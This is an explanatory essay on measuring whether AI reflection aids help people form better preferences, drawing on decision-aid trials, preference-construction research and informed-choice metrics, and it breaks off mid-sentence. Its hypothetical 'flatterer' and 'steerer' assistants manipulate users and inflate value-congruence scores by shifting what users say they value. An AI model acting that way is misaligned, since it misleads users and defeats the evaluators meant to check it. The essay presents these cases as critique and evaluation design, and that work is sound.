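# Measuring whether an AI reflection aid helped users form better preferences

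## What a better preference could mean, and why it cannot be checked directly

A reflection aid is a tool, now usually an AI assistant, meant to help a person form a preference without recommending one. It might ask what matters to the person, raise a consideration they had overlooked, or point out that two things they said conflict. Patient decision aids are an older, similar kind of tool used in medicine. They are leaflets, videos or programs that explain health options and help patients work out what matters to them.

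Testing a reflection aid is harder than testing a tool that answers questions. An evaluator can check an assistant's arithmetic against the right answers, but there is no ground truth (an independent record of the right answer) for a person's real values. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect signs, such as whether the person feels certain, regrets the choice later, or chose in line with the values they stated. All of these signs can improve for reasons unrelated to whether the aid helped.

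A woman has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, but her partner would rather stay. She talks it over with an AI assistant for an evening, and by the end she wants to accept. Is that a better preference than the one she would have reached without the assistant?

"Better" could mean that she is better informed. Before the conversation she knew the salary. Now she also knows that the rent would take up half the raise, and that her partner's objection is mostly about an ailing father. Knowledge tests can assess this. Adequate knowledge is also one of two requirements for what medical researchers call an informed choice. The other is that the choice matches the person's attitude or values.

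A better preference could mean a more coherent one. If a user ranks time with her partner above money but takes a job for the money, her choice needs explaining. The measures of coherence are values-choice congruence (how well the chosen option matches the person's stated values), framing invariance (giving the same preference when the same options are described differently) and, over a longer period, preference stability (giving the same preference when asked again).

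A better preference could also mean one that is more her own, formed by her judgment rather than by the assistant's hints or her mother's idea of a career. Relevant evidence includes studies of steering, which is moving users toward a particular preference whether or not the designer intends it, and process measures, which score how a person deliberated. Later endorsement, meaning that she later approves of the preference she formed that evening, is also relevant to some extent.

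Finally, the preference could be better for her life, in that she and the people around her are doing well two years later. Follow-up surveys of wellbeing are meant to measure this directly. Decisional regret, which is distress or remorse about a past choice, is a less direct measure because it also reflects outcome luck, the part of the result she could not have foreseen.

Felt certainty does not clearly fit any of these four. Researchers measure its absence as decisional conflict, which covers self-reported uncertainty about a choice and the feelings that contribute to it, such as feeling uninformed. But a user might feel certain because she thought the matter through, or because somebody praised her judgment.

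A preference can be better in one of the four senses without being better in the others, and a study of job seekers shows that feeling coherent can differ greatly from being coherent. *Positive illusions of preference consistency* (Wells and Iyengar, 2005) followed graduating students, initially 548, from 11 colleges and universities. Three times between autumn 2001 and May 2002, the students listed up to ten attributes of their ideal job. On average, only 26% of the distinct attributes on the first and last lists appeared on both. (If the lists were equally long, roughly four in ten of the autumn attributes came back in May.) Students also rated how far their preferences had stayed the same, but these ratings had no reliable correlation with the consistency of their lists. Among students who had accepted a job, those who felt more consistent were more satisfied with it. Actual consistency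 was also associated with satisfaction, but about half as strongly.

This evidence is correlational, and students reported their satisfaction and their felt consistency in the same May survey, so satisfied students may have remembered their preferences as steadier than they were. Free lists are also a rough measure, since a person can leave "good colleagues" off a list and still care about colleagues. Still, an evaluator would have learned very little about how steady these students' preferences had been by asking them.

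### Preferences that people build while answering

A large body of psychology suggests that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so even a good questionnaire may not find a true preference already in the woman's mind. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) uses a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate different views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, just as people might report their values with some error, as they do their body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, just as people might simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, and Slovic argues that preferences are often like this.

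His main evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in several settings, including a Las Vegas casino. Players there saw two bets in chips worth 25 cents each. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. When players had to choose between the bets, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the riskier bet, and so did 87% of the people who had chosen the safer one. Which bet those people preferred depends on whether one counts their choices or their prices, and there is no theoretical reason to treat choices as the truer measure.

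Economists saw preference reversals as a threat and tried to get rid of them. Grether and Plott listed thirteen objections and possible artifacts, designed experiments to deal with them, and still found reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That limits the claim, but it helps the woman little, because she will move to this city once or not at all and won't see how the other choice would have turned out. Slovic includes jobs, careers and homes among the choices for which people construct preferences.

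In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. A reflection aid supplies cues throughout each session.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, used imaginary job offers to test how much one cue can change preferences. Eighty undergraduates first rated features such as a short commute, a private office, a high salary and a generous vacation. They then chose between two offers that traded these features off against each other, after being told that one job was in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When the employer called Splendor had the fun location, 92% chose Splendor. When its rival had it, 72% chose the rival. Location is a sensible reason to choose a job, but the students' ratings of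 the other features also moved in favour of the job they picked, even though location has no bearing on how pleasant a private office is. In a second experiment, students were given no location information and were told to hold off deciding. Their ratings still began to shift before they committed to a choice, clearly among those who went on to choose one employer but not reliably among those who chose the other.

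The shifts did not last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the task and found that a week after the choice, ratings of how desirable the features were had returned to about where they began. In a larger experiment, three of four groups of choosers were back at their starting point within about a quarter of an hour. Simon and colleagues suggest that the temporary shift makes the options seem more different in value, reduces conflict over the decision and lets people choose with confidence, and that its fading may later produce regret.

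The students in these experiments were choosing between fictional employers with nothing at stake, whereas the woman will go back over her decision for months, so the timing may not carry over. The students mostly chose in line with what they had favoured at the outset, and the shifts strengthened those leanings without reversing them. This suggests that people can construct a preference partly from leanings they already have.

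If the assistant asks the woman for her values at the end of the evening, they will tend to fit her choice, partly because the choice has shaped them. Any aid that brings her to a decision will therefore produce some of that agreement, whether or not it improved her preference. Asking before the conversation avoids this problem, but then the evaluator would count an honest change of mind as a mismatch.

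*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) is an AI example of this circularity. It tests a system that learns an individual's values through reflective dialogue. In one of its two studies, participants commented on whether a simulated apple-picker behaved "respectfully" toward its neighbours. A language model guessed which features each participant was using and proposed others to consider, and the participant responded. Afterwards the same participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers measured how well a model given the dialogue as context predicted those labels. Across the two studies, with 30 participants, it was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue.

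Blair and colleagues wanted to predict what users would say, and the test is fair for that purpose, but it would be a poor test of whether the dialogue had improved anybody's preferences. If the language model suggested orchard boundaries as a feature and the participant adopted it, the labels would reflect the suggestion and the model would predict them well. The score would rise whether or not the idea had helped the participant.

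If people have no existing preference to uncover, evaluators can still ask whether they constructed one well. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a "building code" to guard against faults in the construction. Slovic goes further and locates truth in the process, not the outcome. This is the best argument for process measures, but someone has to choose the rules, and poorly chosen rules will reward people for deliberating in the approved style.

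### Fit with the facts and fit with oneself

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for judgments: correspondence, which is how well a judgment matches an outside fact, and coherence, which is whether it is consistent with the person's other commitments or with the rules of logic and probability. A weather forecaster can meet either standard without the other. For example, her probabilities may add up correctly and still be wrong about the rain.

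In *Are patient decision aids effective?*, Shaffer and Hulsey (2009) used the distinction to explain why researchers disagreed about whether the same aids worked. Researchers in the correspondence camp could not test whether patients picked the best treatment, because designers make these aids for cases with no single best treatment. A man with localised prostate cancer, for example, may have to weigh a small reduction in the chance that the cancer spreads against a large chance of impotence or incontinence from surgery, and no laboratory result can show how much he should mind either. These researchers used survival, physical function and quality of life as measures instead. Only seven of the 35 trials in a 2003 review had measured health outcomes, and five of those found no significant difference.

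Other researchers asked whether patients chose in line with their stated values, and the aids did better on this measure. Researchers largely came to accept this coherence standard. A 2006 symposium on the aids adopted a definition under which patients decide well when they know the relevant facts and their choice fits what they value, and a later meta-analysis excluded health outcomes.

Shaffer and Hulsey object to dropping either standard, and their reasons apply almost unchanged to the job offer. Health outcomes take years to arrive, and people rate the same decision as wiser when it turns out well. Coherence can be measured right away, but only against the patient's stated values, and exercises meant to clarify those values may help determine them. The values also rest on forecasts of feeling, which people often get wrong. Dialysis patients report a better quality of life than healthy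 people predict for them. The woman makes the same kind of forecast when she imagines her weekends in a city where she knows nobody.

In her case, correspondence can settle the factual parts (the rent, the commute, whether the promised promotion exists) and eventually provide some very noisy evidence of how her life went. It cannot show how her life would have gone had she stayed. Trials that randomise many people can overcome this problem for the average user, but not for her. Coherence tests whether her choice fits her stated values. Neither standard tests whether the preference is her own. An assistant could use only true facts to talk her into a set of values and a matching choice, and her preference would still meet both standards.

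### When the score parts from the goal

When the outcome of interest comes late or can't be measured directly, evaluators use surrogate outcomes, which are measurements available early that stand in for a result people care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Shaffer and Hulsey place regret and decisional conflict outside both of Hammond's standards and call such variables, at best, indicators of good judgment.

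An indicator can be perfectly respectable until somebody starts optimising it. Write the score as

S = T + E

where T is the part that comes from the target, say careful thought about the move, and E is everything else that raises or lowers the score. Among people who have had no aid, E may be little more than noise. S then tracks T, and a validation study reports a decent correlation. Now a developer trains an assistant to raise S, or merely keeps whichever version of the assistant scores higher with users. A point of E counts exactly as much as a point of T. If a point of T takes half an hour of uncomfortable questions and a point of E takes one warm sentence, most of the gain will come from E. The old correlation is no protection, because it described people whom nobody was trying to make score well. Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law.

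In advice to patients, Slovic suggests that a strong rationale might protect them from regret and make the consequences of a decision easier to accept. That may well be good advice, but it also means that an assistant could lower a user's regret, without anyone cheating, by supplying a persuasive rationale for whatever she chose, even if she made the choice badly.

### Four assistants

It helps to imagine four assistants, each of which spends the same evening with the woman.

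The careful helper asks what the raise is for, notices that she has not mentioned her partner's father, and asks what she would need to know before deciding. It gives her the arguments on both sides and lets her weigh them, and she may end up less sure than she was before.

A flattering reflection aid infers that a user is leaning toward taking a job, agrees with her, and tells her that her reasons are excellent and her instincts are sound. She feels clear, supported and consistent, but she has learned nothing. Such flattery is a likely cause of premature closure, which is settling on a choice before weighing the relevant considerations.

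The steerer moves users toward accepting the offer. Perhaps its developers prefer bold career moves, or perhaps the habit came out of training and nobody has noticed. It can do this without lying. In the experiment with the fictional employers, one true and relevant fact was enough to swing most of the choices and shift the other ratings in the same direction. The steerer asks the user about salary first and about her partner last, and afterwards her stated values match her choice very well. If moving suits most people who get such offers, the steerer's users will also report good lives.

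The fourth assistant chats about hobbies, spending an hour on her pottery class without mentioning the job. It controls for other things that could raise a score, such as a better mood after an hour of pleasant attention, a night's delay, or filling in a questionnaire twice. If a score rises as much after this chat as after careful questioning, the rise is not evidence that reflection helped.

A useful measure has to rank the careful helper above the other three. Comparing the helper's users with people who had no assistant cannot establish that ranking, because the flatterer's users might outscore those people by a wider margin. On any scale that rewards certainty right after the conversation, the helper could easily come last.

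## 209 trials of patient decision aids: which outcomes improved

Most of the randomised evidence on tools that help people choose by their own values comes from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, first reviewed patient decision aids in 2003 and has updated the review several times. The latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The aids in these trials addressed 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or take a screening test for prostate cancer.

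The trials compared an aid with "usual care", which could mean a general leaflet, a risk assessment, material on an unrelated topic or nothing.

| Outcome | Aid compared with usual care | 95% interval | Trials | Participants | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matches values | risk ratio 1.75 | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | 9,377 | moderate |
| Knowledge (0–100) | +11.90 points | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 | 25,492 | high |
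| Accurate perception of risks | risk ratio 1.94 | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | 7,796 | high |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | −10.02 points | −12.31 to −7.74 | 58 | 12,104 | high |
| Feeling unclear about values (0–100) | −7.86 points | −9.69 to −6.02 | 55 | 11,880 | high |
| Passive role (the clinician decides) | risk ratio 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | 4,348 | high |
| Regret (0–100) | −1.23 points | −3.05 to 0.59 | 22 | 3,707 | high |

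A risk ratio divides the share of people with some outcome, good or bad, in one group by the share in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.72 means that the share of people who left the decision to their clinician was 28% lower with an aid. In the previous edition, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) reported that 289 in 1,000 people in usual care made an informed choice in line with their values. If that share still holds, a ratio of 1.75 brings it to about 506 in 1,000 with an aid. That is a big improvement, but about half the people with an aid would still not make such a choice.

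A mean difference is one group's average score minus the other's, so zero means no difference. A twelve-point difference in knowledge is two or three more right answers on a twenty-question test. The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and regret is the only row where that range includes zero.

"High" certainty means that further research is very unlikely to change the reviewers' confidence in the estimate. The effect may still be small, and the questionnaire may not measure what it is named for.

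### Many tests of knowledge, few of fit

About half of the 209 trials contributed to the result on knowledge, but only a tenth contributed to the result on values, which is odd because the aids exist to help people choose what suits them. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health treatment or screening*, rates confidence in the values result as only moderate because few trials contributed to it.

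The finding that decision aids improve knowledge is solid but narrower than it looks. In the trials covered by the 2017 edition, researchers based the test questions on the aid's contents. People who had read the aid did better on these questions, but that doesn't prove they had learned what they personally needed to know.

The result on values also partly reflects knowledge. Eight of the ten trials behind the 2017 figure counted a choice as a success only if the person also scored above the midpoint of a knowledge scale. In an invented example, 60% of people choose in line with their values with or without an aid, and the aid raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 45% to 80%. If passing the test and choosing in line with one's values are unrelated, successes rise from 27% to 48%. That is a risk ratio of 1.78, slightly more than the pooled result, even though the aid did not help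 people choose in line with their values. The real aids may well have improved both knowledge and the fit between values and choice, but the pooled ratio cannot show whether they improved both or only knowledge.

The reviewers rated 34 of the 209 trials at high risk of bias on at least one item. Because of missing information, in 161 trials they could not tell whether participants and staff knew who had received the aid, and in 100 they could not tell whether researchers had reported all their outcomes. Knowing that they had received the aid could easily make participants feel better informed, but it is much less likely to help them answer a question about surgical risk correctly, so the self-ratings deserve more suspicion than the knowledge scores.

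*Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, a separate meta-analysis, was more critical of the evidence from self-ratings. It graded the evidence on decisional conflict immediately after an aid as very low in certainty. Across 27 trials, conflict at that point was 0.29 standard deviations lower with an aid. In the six trials that measured it again one to six months later, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero.

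Without a comparison group, improvement from other causes can also be mistaken for an effect of the aid. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients who received counselling and a decision aid saw their conflict scores fall from 43 to 9 out of 100. Patients who received counselling alone went from 57 to 10, and after adjustment the aid made no difference to total scores. The study was small, with 74 patients in the main comparison.

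### Exercises that clarify values

A patient decision aid combines facts with reflection. The woman with the job offer can look up rents on her own, so she mostly needs help with reflection. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reflection in *Clarifying Values* (2021). They collected randomised trials of 43 exercises in which people rate, rank or discuss what matters to them, and compared these with no exercise or with encouraging people to think about their values.

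The exercises helped a little. In the 11 trials that measured it, they reduced choices at odds with people's stated values by 4 percentage points (interval 2 to 6). Across 14 trials, decisional conflict fell by a fifth of a standard deviation. The 4-point reduction is far smaller than the 20-odd points implied by the Cochrane ratio. The comparison is rough, because the Cochrane trials tested whole aids and mostly counted knowledge as well. Still, it suggests much of the Cochrane gain came from giving people information, and less from helping them work out what they cared about.

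Multicriteria decision analysis did better on congruence than the other types of exercise. The user rates how much each feature matters, and a program calculates which option fits those ratings best. Witteman and colleagues point out that this advantage may arise because the exercise resembles the outcome measure. A patient who is shown that surgery best fits their ratings has in effect been told which choice will count as congruent. An AI assistant could do the same by telling the woman that she ranked her partner above money and that staying therefore fits her values. Her score would go up even if the ranking didn't deserve that much trust.

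In 18 of the 43 trials, participants faced a hypothetical decision and so had little at stake. Studies that strongly influenced the congruence result included experiments that asked adults to imagine having colon cancer. The reviewers found no difference in results between real and hypothetical decisions, but they asked for more trials of real ones.

The trials in this literature most similar to an AI conversation tested open discussion, and their results were not strong. In a trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussion improved communication about future care but increased distress and left conflict and wellbeing unchanged. Results were more encouraging in a trial of 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding, where discussion reduced the use of a more invasive treatment and raised satisfaction, whereas information alone did not change which treatments women chose.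 *Decision Coaching for People Making Healthcare Decisions*, a review of one-to-one support from trained people, found seven studies that added coaching to evidence-based information, but the evidence was too weak to say whether the coaching improved anything.

In a more recent review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about the structured exercises. They found 50 studies of exercises that quantify a patient's preferences, for instance by asking for repeated choices between hypothetical treatments. Only nine were randomised, and the reviewers call the evidence on effectiveness "sparse and mixed". They count three of seven controlled studies as finding lower decisional conflict, but in their results section they describe one of the three as finding no overall difference.

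Van Til and colleagues also could not confirm Witteman and colleagues' finding, from direct comparisons, that showing users more personalised results makes their choices fit better. The newer review includes many uncontrolled studies and neither pools results nor rates study quality, so it does not overturn the small positive effect, but it does make any particular exercise hard to recommend.

### Why regret did not fall

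People who used decision aids knew more, and they more often made informed choices that matched their values, but they regretted their choices about as much as people who didn't use the aids. The interval rules out an average drop in regret of much more than three points, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain this result. A smaller meta-analysis, *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids for Postmastectomy Breast Reconstruction*, also found no clear difference in regret, but it included only three trials and could have missed a moderate difference.

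Perhaps patients had little regret for an aid to reduce. The two groups in *Mainstream genetic testing for women with ovarian cancer provides a solid basis* had average regret scores of 12.9 and 9.7 out of 100. But regret can be higher in other settings, and patients in *Relationships among social support, decision self-efficacy, and decision regret in colorectal chemotherapy cancer patients* averaged 52.5.

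The questionnaire could also fail to detect what an aid changes. Regret depends partly on luck, since a well-informed patient can still suffer a rare complication. Timing also matters. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which an exercise reduced regret, but not until a year after the decision took effect.

Knowledge might even create some regret, though the evidence is mixed. *Shared decision-making and the lessons learned about decision regret in cancer patients* describes regretful patients who say in hindsight that they had too little information. But in a Canadian survey, *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, people who had known nothing about the available options reported about three points less regret than people who had known about all of them. Neither finding establishes a cause, but someone who knows exactly what she turned down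 plausibly has more to regret, which could offset part of the benefit of choosing well.

The choices may have been no better, which would be the least welcome explanation. The gain in informed, matching choices could come mostly from the knowledge requirement, as in the invented example above. Even if the choices did fit people better, that might not matter much to their lives, because many of these aids deal with decisions where no option is clearly best.

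Average regret is probably too insensitive to show whether the aids help. As noted earlier, an aid moves about 22 people in every 100 into the group who make an informed choice in line with their values. If each of them had ten points less regret, which would be a substantial benefit, and nobody else were affected, the average for all 100 would fall by only 2.2 points, well within the interval that the reviewers describe as no difference. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence against the aids and no evidence for them. This is a reason to hesitate before making average regret the main outcome in a trial of an AI reflection aid.

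### What carries over to an open-ended conversation

Researchers can use the same basic design to study AI assistants, randomly assigning people facing real decisions to an assistant or to something else and measuring several outcomes without assuming that they will change together. The knowledge results also give some reason for optimism, since an assistant that gets its facts right should be able to teach people about their options.

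That condition is harder to meet for an assistant than for a leaflet, because experts can check every line of a leaflet before the trial starts, while an assistant writes new text for each user. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a feasibility study, found preliminary signs that a language model could help patients reflect on their treatment preferences, but rheumatologists gave the model only modest ratings for factual consistency.

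Slant is also easier to find in a fixed text. The aids in the 2017 edition changed what people chose: 12% fewer had or wanted a blood test for prostate cancer, and 65% more started a new diabetes drug. Those shifts might reflect better understanding or a biased presentation, and a critic can read the aids and argue for either explanation. To examine an assistant the same way, the critic would need to read thousands of conversations. An assistant that steered users with only accurate facts could still improve every outcome in the Cochrane table.

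Chatbots may also produce a different pattern of results. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a pilot trial in which users of a chatbot about hereditary cancer averaged 17.5 on regret, against 37.1 in the comparison group. Their decisional conflict was also about 20 points lower, but their knowledge rose by only 0.57 points out of ten, against 0.36 in the comparison group. The researchers call the trial exploratory and underpowered, so the results may not replicate. If they do, it would be important to know whether the chatbot helped people think or only reassured them, since they felt so much better after learning so little.

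There is no agreed list of facts to test for the woman with the job offer. Some facts can be checked, such as the rent and the terms of the contract, but she may most need to know how her partner would feel about a year apart. There is no fixed list of considerations either. Participants could add their own features to the exercise in only three of the 50 studies that van Til and colleagues reviewed, but a good conversation might depend largely on a consideration nobody had thought to list.

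Her options can also change during the conversation. Cochrane's reviewers can pool results because patients choose between set options, such as surgery and physiotherapy, and researchers can code whether each choice matches the patient's values. The woman might instead decide to ask the new employer for three days a week of remote work. Helping her reach that plan could be the most useful thing the assistant did, but a measure that offered only "accept" and "decline" would miss it.

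## The measure of informed choice: whether the choice matches stated values

To report that an aid helped people choose by their own values, researchers need to score how well each choice matches those values. Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001), in *A measure of informed choice*, proposed the method that trials of decision aids have used most. They define a choice as informed if the person has adequate knowledge, chooses in line with their values, and acts on the choice. Their questionnaire, now called the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, has eight questions on knowledge and four on the person's attitude to the option. Researchers then check what the person did.

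They turn each of the three parts into one of two values, which gives eight combinations. For a screening test they are:

| Knowledge | Attitude to the test | Takes the test | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | Yes | **Yes** |
| Good | Negative | No | **Yes** |
| Good | Positive | No | No |
| Good | Negative | Yes | No |
| Poor | Positive | Yes | No |
| Poor | Negative | No | No |
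| Poor | Positive | No | No |
| Poor | Negative | Yes | No |

A well-informed refusal scores the same as a well-informed acceptance, so the measure suits a tool that isn't supposed to recommend anything. If people have poor knowledge, their choice doesn't count as informed, even if it fits their attitude.

The definition mentions values, but the questions measure attitude to one option, which can differ from values. In *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, Dutch researchers had pregnant women rate a scan on four five-point scales: negative to positive, difficult to easy, frightening to not frightening, and not reassuring to reassuring. They counted a total above 14 as a positive attitude and a total below 10 as a negative one. If the woman with the job offer rated the move this way, she might give it 5 for positive, 1 for easy, 1 for not frightening and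 2 for reassuring. Her total of 9 would count as a negative attitude, so she would fail the test if she moved. But she may be moving because she thinks it is worth it, even though it frightens her.

### Cut-offs and timing

The result also depends on the cut-off between good and poor knowledge. The Dutch researchers required four right answers out of six. The protocol for *Informed shared decision-making supported by decision coaches for women*, a trial about an early form of breast cancer, requires eight out of twelve (67%, although the protocol states 75%). In *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a trial with multiple sclerosis patients, the researchers planned to set the cut-off at the score that the best 30% of patients reached at the start, so roughly 70% would count as uninformed at that point, however much they knew.

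Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, criticise these thresholds and the reduction of informed choice to a single yes or no. With a cut-off of four right answers out of six, an aid that raises everybody from three to four moves the whole group from uninformed to informed, but an aid that raises everybody from four to six changes nobody's classification. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* acknowledges that its main outcome depends on the cut-offs as well as on the choice of what to measure.

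Researchers also ask about different things at different times. The multiple sclerosis researchers planned to ask one attitude question straight after the last consultation and a question about treatment six months later. *Informed Choice in the German Mammography Screening Program* used women's intentions in place of their behaviour. A woman who has just said on a questionnaire that she likes the idea of a test will probably also say that she intends to have it, so attitudes are more likely to match intentions than actions.

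More options create another problem. The breast cancer trial offers four and counts a choice as a match if the woman has a positive attitude to the one she takes, so a woman who feels positive about all four will match whichever she picks. An assistant that made its users feel positive about every option would therefore score very well.

### Predicting the matching option from a person's goals

Researchers can ask people what they want from an option instead of how they feel about it. *Measuring Decision Quality* (Sepucha and Fowler, 2013) describes questionnaires, called decision quality instruments, that do this for particular medical decisions. In the knee replacement questionnaire, patients rate five goals from 0 to 10: relieving pain, not being limited by it, avoiding surgery, avoiding long-term pain medicine and avoiding a long recovery. They also answer questions that test their knowledge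 and say what they discussed with their doctors. Researchers report the three parts separately.

The measure of informed choice tests knowledge directly because people are poor judges of how much they know. In a national US survey covering nine common medical decisions, Sepucha and colleagues found no correlation between how informed people felt and whether they could answer factual questions.

Sepucha and Fowler tried three ways of scoring the match:

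- **Simple match.** Ask which treatment the patient wanted and check whether it is the one they got.
- **Dissonance score.** Take the goals that count against the treatment the patient received, and average the ratings they gave those goals. A high average suggests a poor match.
- **Concordance score.** Use all the ratings to predict the treatment by logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

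For knee surgery the regression has the form

P(surgery) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅))

where x₁ to x₅ are the patient's ratings. The weights b₀ to b₅ come from fitting the equation to what patients in the sample did. If the predicted probability is above 0.5 and the patient had surgery, the researchers count a match. They also count one if it is below 0.5 and the patient did not have surgery.

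The three scores can give different results for the same person. A hypothetical patient rates pain relief 10, and avoiding surgery and avoiding a long recovery 8 each. She asks for surgery and gets it. She passes the simple match, but her dissonance score is 8 out of 10, which suggests a poor match. If most patients with similar ratings did not have surgery, the regression might put her chance of surgery at 0.4, and she would fail that test too. She may hate hospitals but hate the pain more. The dissonance score can't reflect that because it leaves out the reasons for surgery and weights all the reasons against it equally.

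The regression does weight the goals, but it uses the same weights for the whole population. A match therefore means that the patient chose what people with her ratings tend to choose. If the surgeons at a hospital press everybody toward surgery, an equation fitted to their patients will predict surgery, and the patients who gave in will be counted as matches. The same would happen if a developer fitted the equation to people who had all used its assistant. Sepucha and Fowler add that the list of goals may omit what mattered most to a patient, and that the method needs exactly two options. It therefore could not include the woman's plan to ask for remote work.

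Sepucha and Fowler settle on the simple match for routine use, while granting that it is an easy test to pass. The test has some use in surgery, because whether patients get the operation they want also depends on a doctor. About 25% of respondents with herniated discs or osteoarthritis did not get the treatment they said they had wanted, against about 10% of those with breast cancer. The woman's answer to the employer depends on nobody else, so almost everyone in her position would pass. Sepucha and Fowler also count "I am not sure" as a failure to match. That makes sense for a clinic about to operate, but an evaluator who copied the rule would mark down an assistant whose user had good reason to be undecided.

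### Whether the definition changes the result

Sepucha and Ozanne reviewed the literature in 2010 and found no consensus on how to define or measure the match between choices and values. In *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values*, Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2016) found similar inconsistency in trials of decision aids. Only 18 of the 115 trials they screened had measured the match. Eight used Marteau and colleagues' measure, seven used various other methods, and three did not make their method clear.

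Eleven of the trials gave usable numbers. An earlier conference report of the analysis, *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2015), found that an average of 38.2% of choices matched patients' values without an aid and 49.5% with one. Only four of the 18 trials found a statistically significant difference. Without an aid, the share ranged from 12.2% to 67% across trials. Patients facing different decisions surely differ, but a 55-point range, compared with an average effect of 11 points, suggests that the trials also measured matching differently.

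In the eight trials that used Marteau and colleagues' measure, people with an aid were 48% more likely to make a choice that matched their values, with an interval from 1% to 116%. Pooling three trials with other measures gave no significant effect. The benefit may depend on how a match is defined, but three trials could easily miss a real effect, and the type of decision might explain the difference instead, since the eight trials all concerned screening. Munro and colleagues call the effect small and think it may be an underestimate. Results also varied widely between the trials behind the larger Cochrane ratio of 1.75, and RNAO's *Evidence Profile Q1*, compiled by an Ontario nurses' association, attributes 92% of that variation to something other than chance.

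### Agreement that chance would produce

A high rate of matching can also arise without any connection between what people value and what they do. Suppose 90% of the people offered a large raise like the idea of the job and 90% accept it. If attitude and choice are unrelated, the share who match is

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

An evaluator who reported that 82% of users chose in line with their attitude would be reporting only that the job was popular.

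This gives the steerer an easy way to raise its score. Suppose that, without its help, 60% of users like the job and 60% accept it, again with no connection between the two. Then 52% of users' choices match their values by chance. The steerer praises the job until 90% like it and 90% accept. Now 82% match, a gain of 30 points, although the evaluator still can't predict a user's choice any better by knowing what she values.

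The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the popular job, 82% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5. When users split evenly on both attitude and choice, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 82% gives a kappa of 0.64. Blair and colleagues cite a convention in which a kappa below 0 is poor agreement and one above 0.8 is nearly perfect.

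Kappa would detect this steerer because it stays at zero for the steerer's users throughout. But kappa becomes unstable when nearly everyone agrees. In a group of 100 with 90% liking the job and 90% accepting it, the result depends on the ten people who dislike it. If five of them decline, kappa is 0.44, and if six do, it is 0.56. An evaluator should report kappa with an interval and the raw counts.

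### A higher score with no change in choices

Correcting for chance does not protect the measure against an assistant that changes what people say they value. Suppose 100 people have job offers in other cities. Before talking to an assistant, each says whether career or family matters more and what they intend to do. Afterwards, all of them do what they had intended, but 25 have changed their answer about which matters more.

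| What matters more | Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Accept | 30 | 50 |
| Career | Decline | 10 | 5 |
| Family | Accept | 30 | 10 |
| Family | Decline | 30 | 35 |

At the start, 30 people put career first and intend to accept, and 30 put family first and intend to decline, so 60 match. Afterwards 85 match, although 60 people still accept and 40 still decline. Kappa also rises, from 0.23 to 0.69, because the new values do match the choices.

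The flattering assistant could produce this table without trying to deceive anyone. For example, a user who puts family first but wants the job might mention that she feels guilty. The assistant replies that she clearly takes her talents seriously. She likes that description and puts career first on the questionnaire. Students' ratings of job features shifted to favor the job they were choosing even without an assistant, and researchers have measured shifts in stated values after conversations with chatbots.

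The table would look the same if the 25 had thought hard and discovered something true. One of them might have realised that what he called devotion to his family was mostly fear of his father's disapproval. His final match would be the same as that of the woman who liked a compliment.

### When an AI describes a person's values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, used a method they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit to observe people as an AI told them what they valued. Twenty participants, all in their twenties, chatted for several weeks with "Day", a companion built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions didn't mention values, and the conversations covered work, friends, games and dinner plans. Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, such as achievement, humility and care for nature. A language model then used each participant's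 chats to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf.

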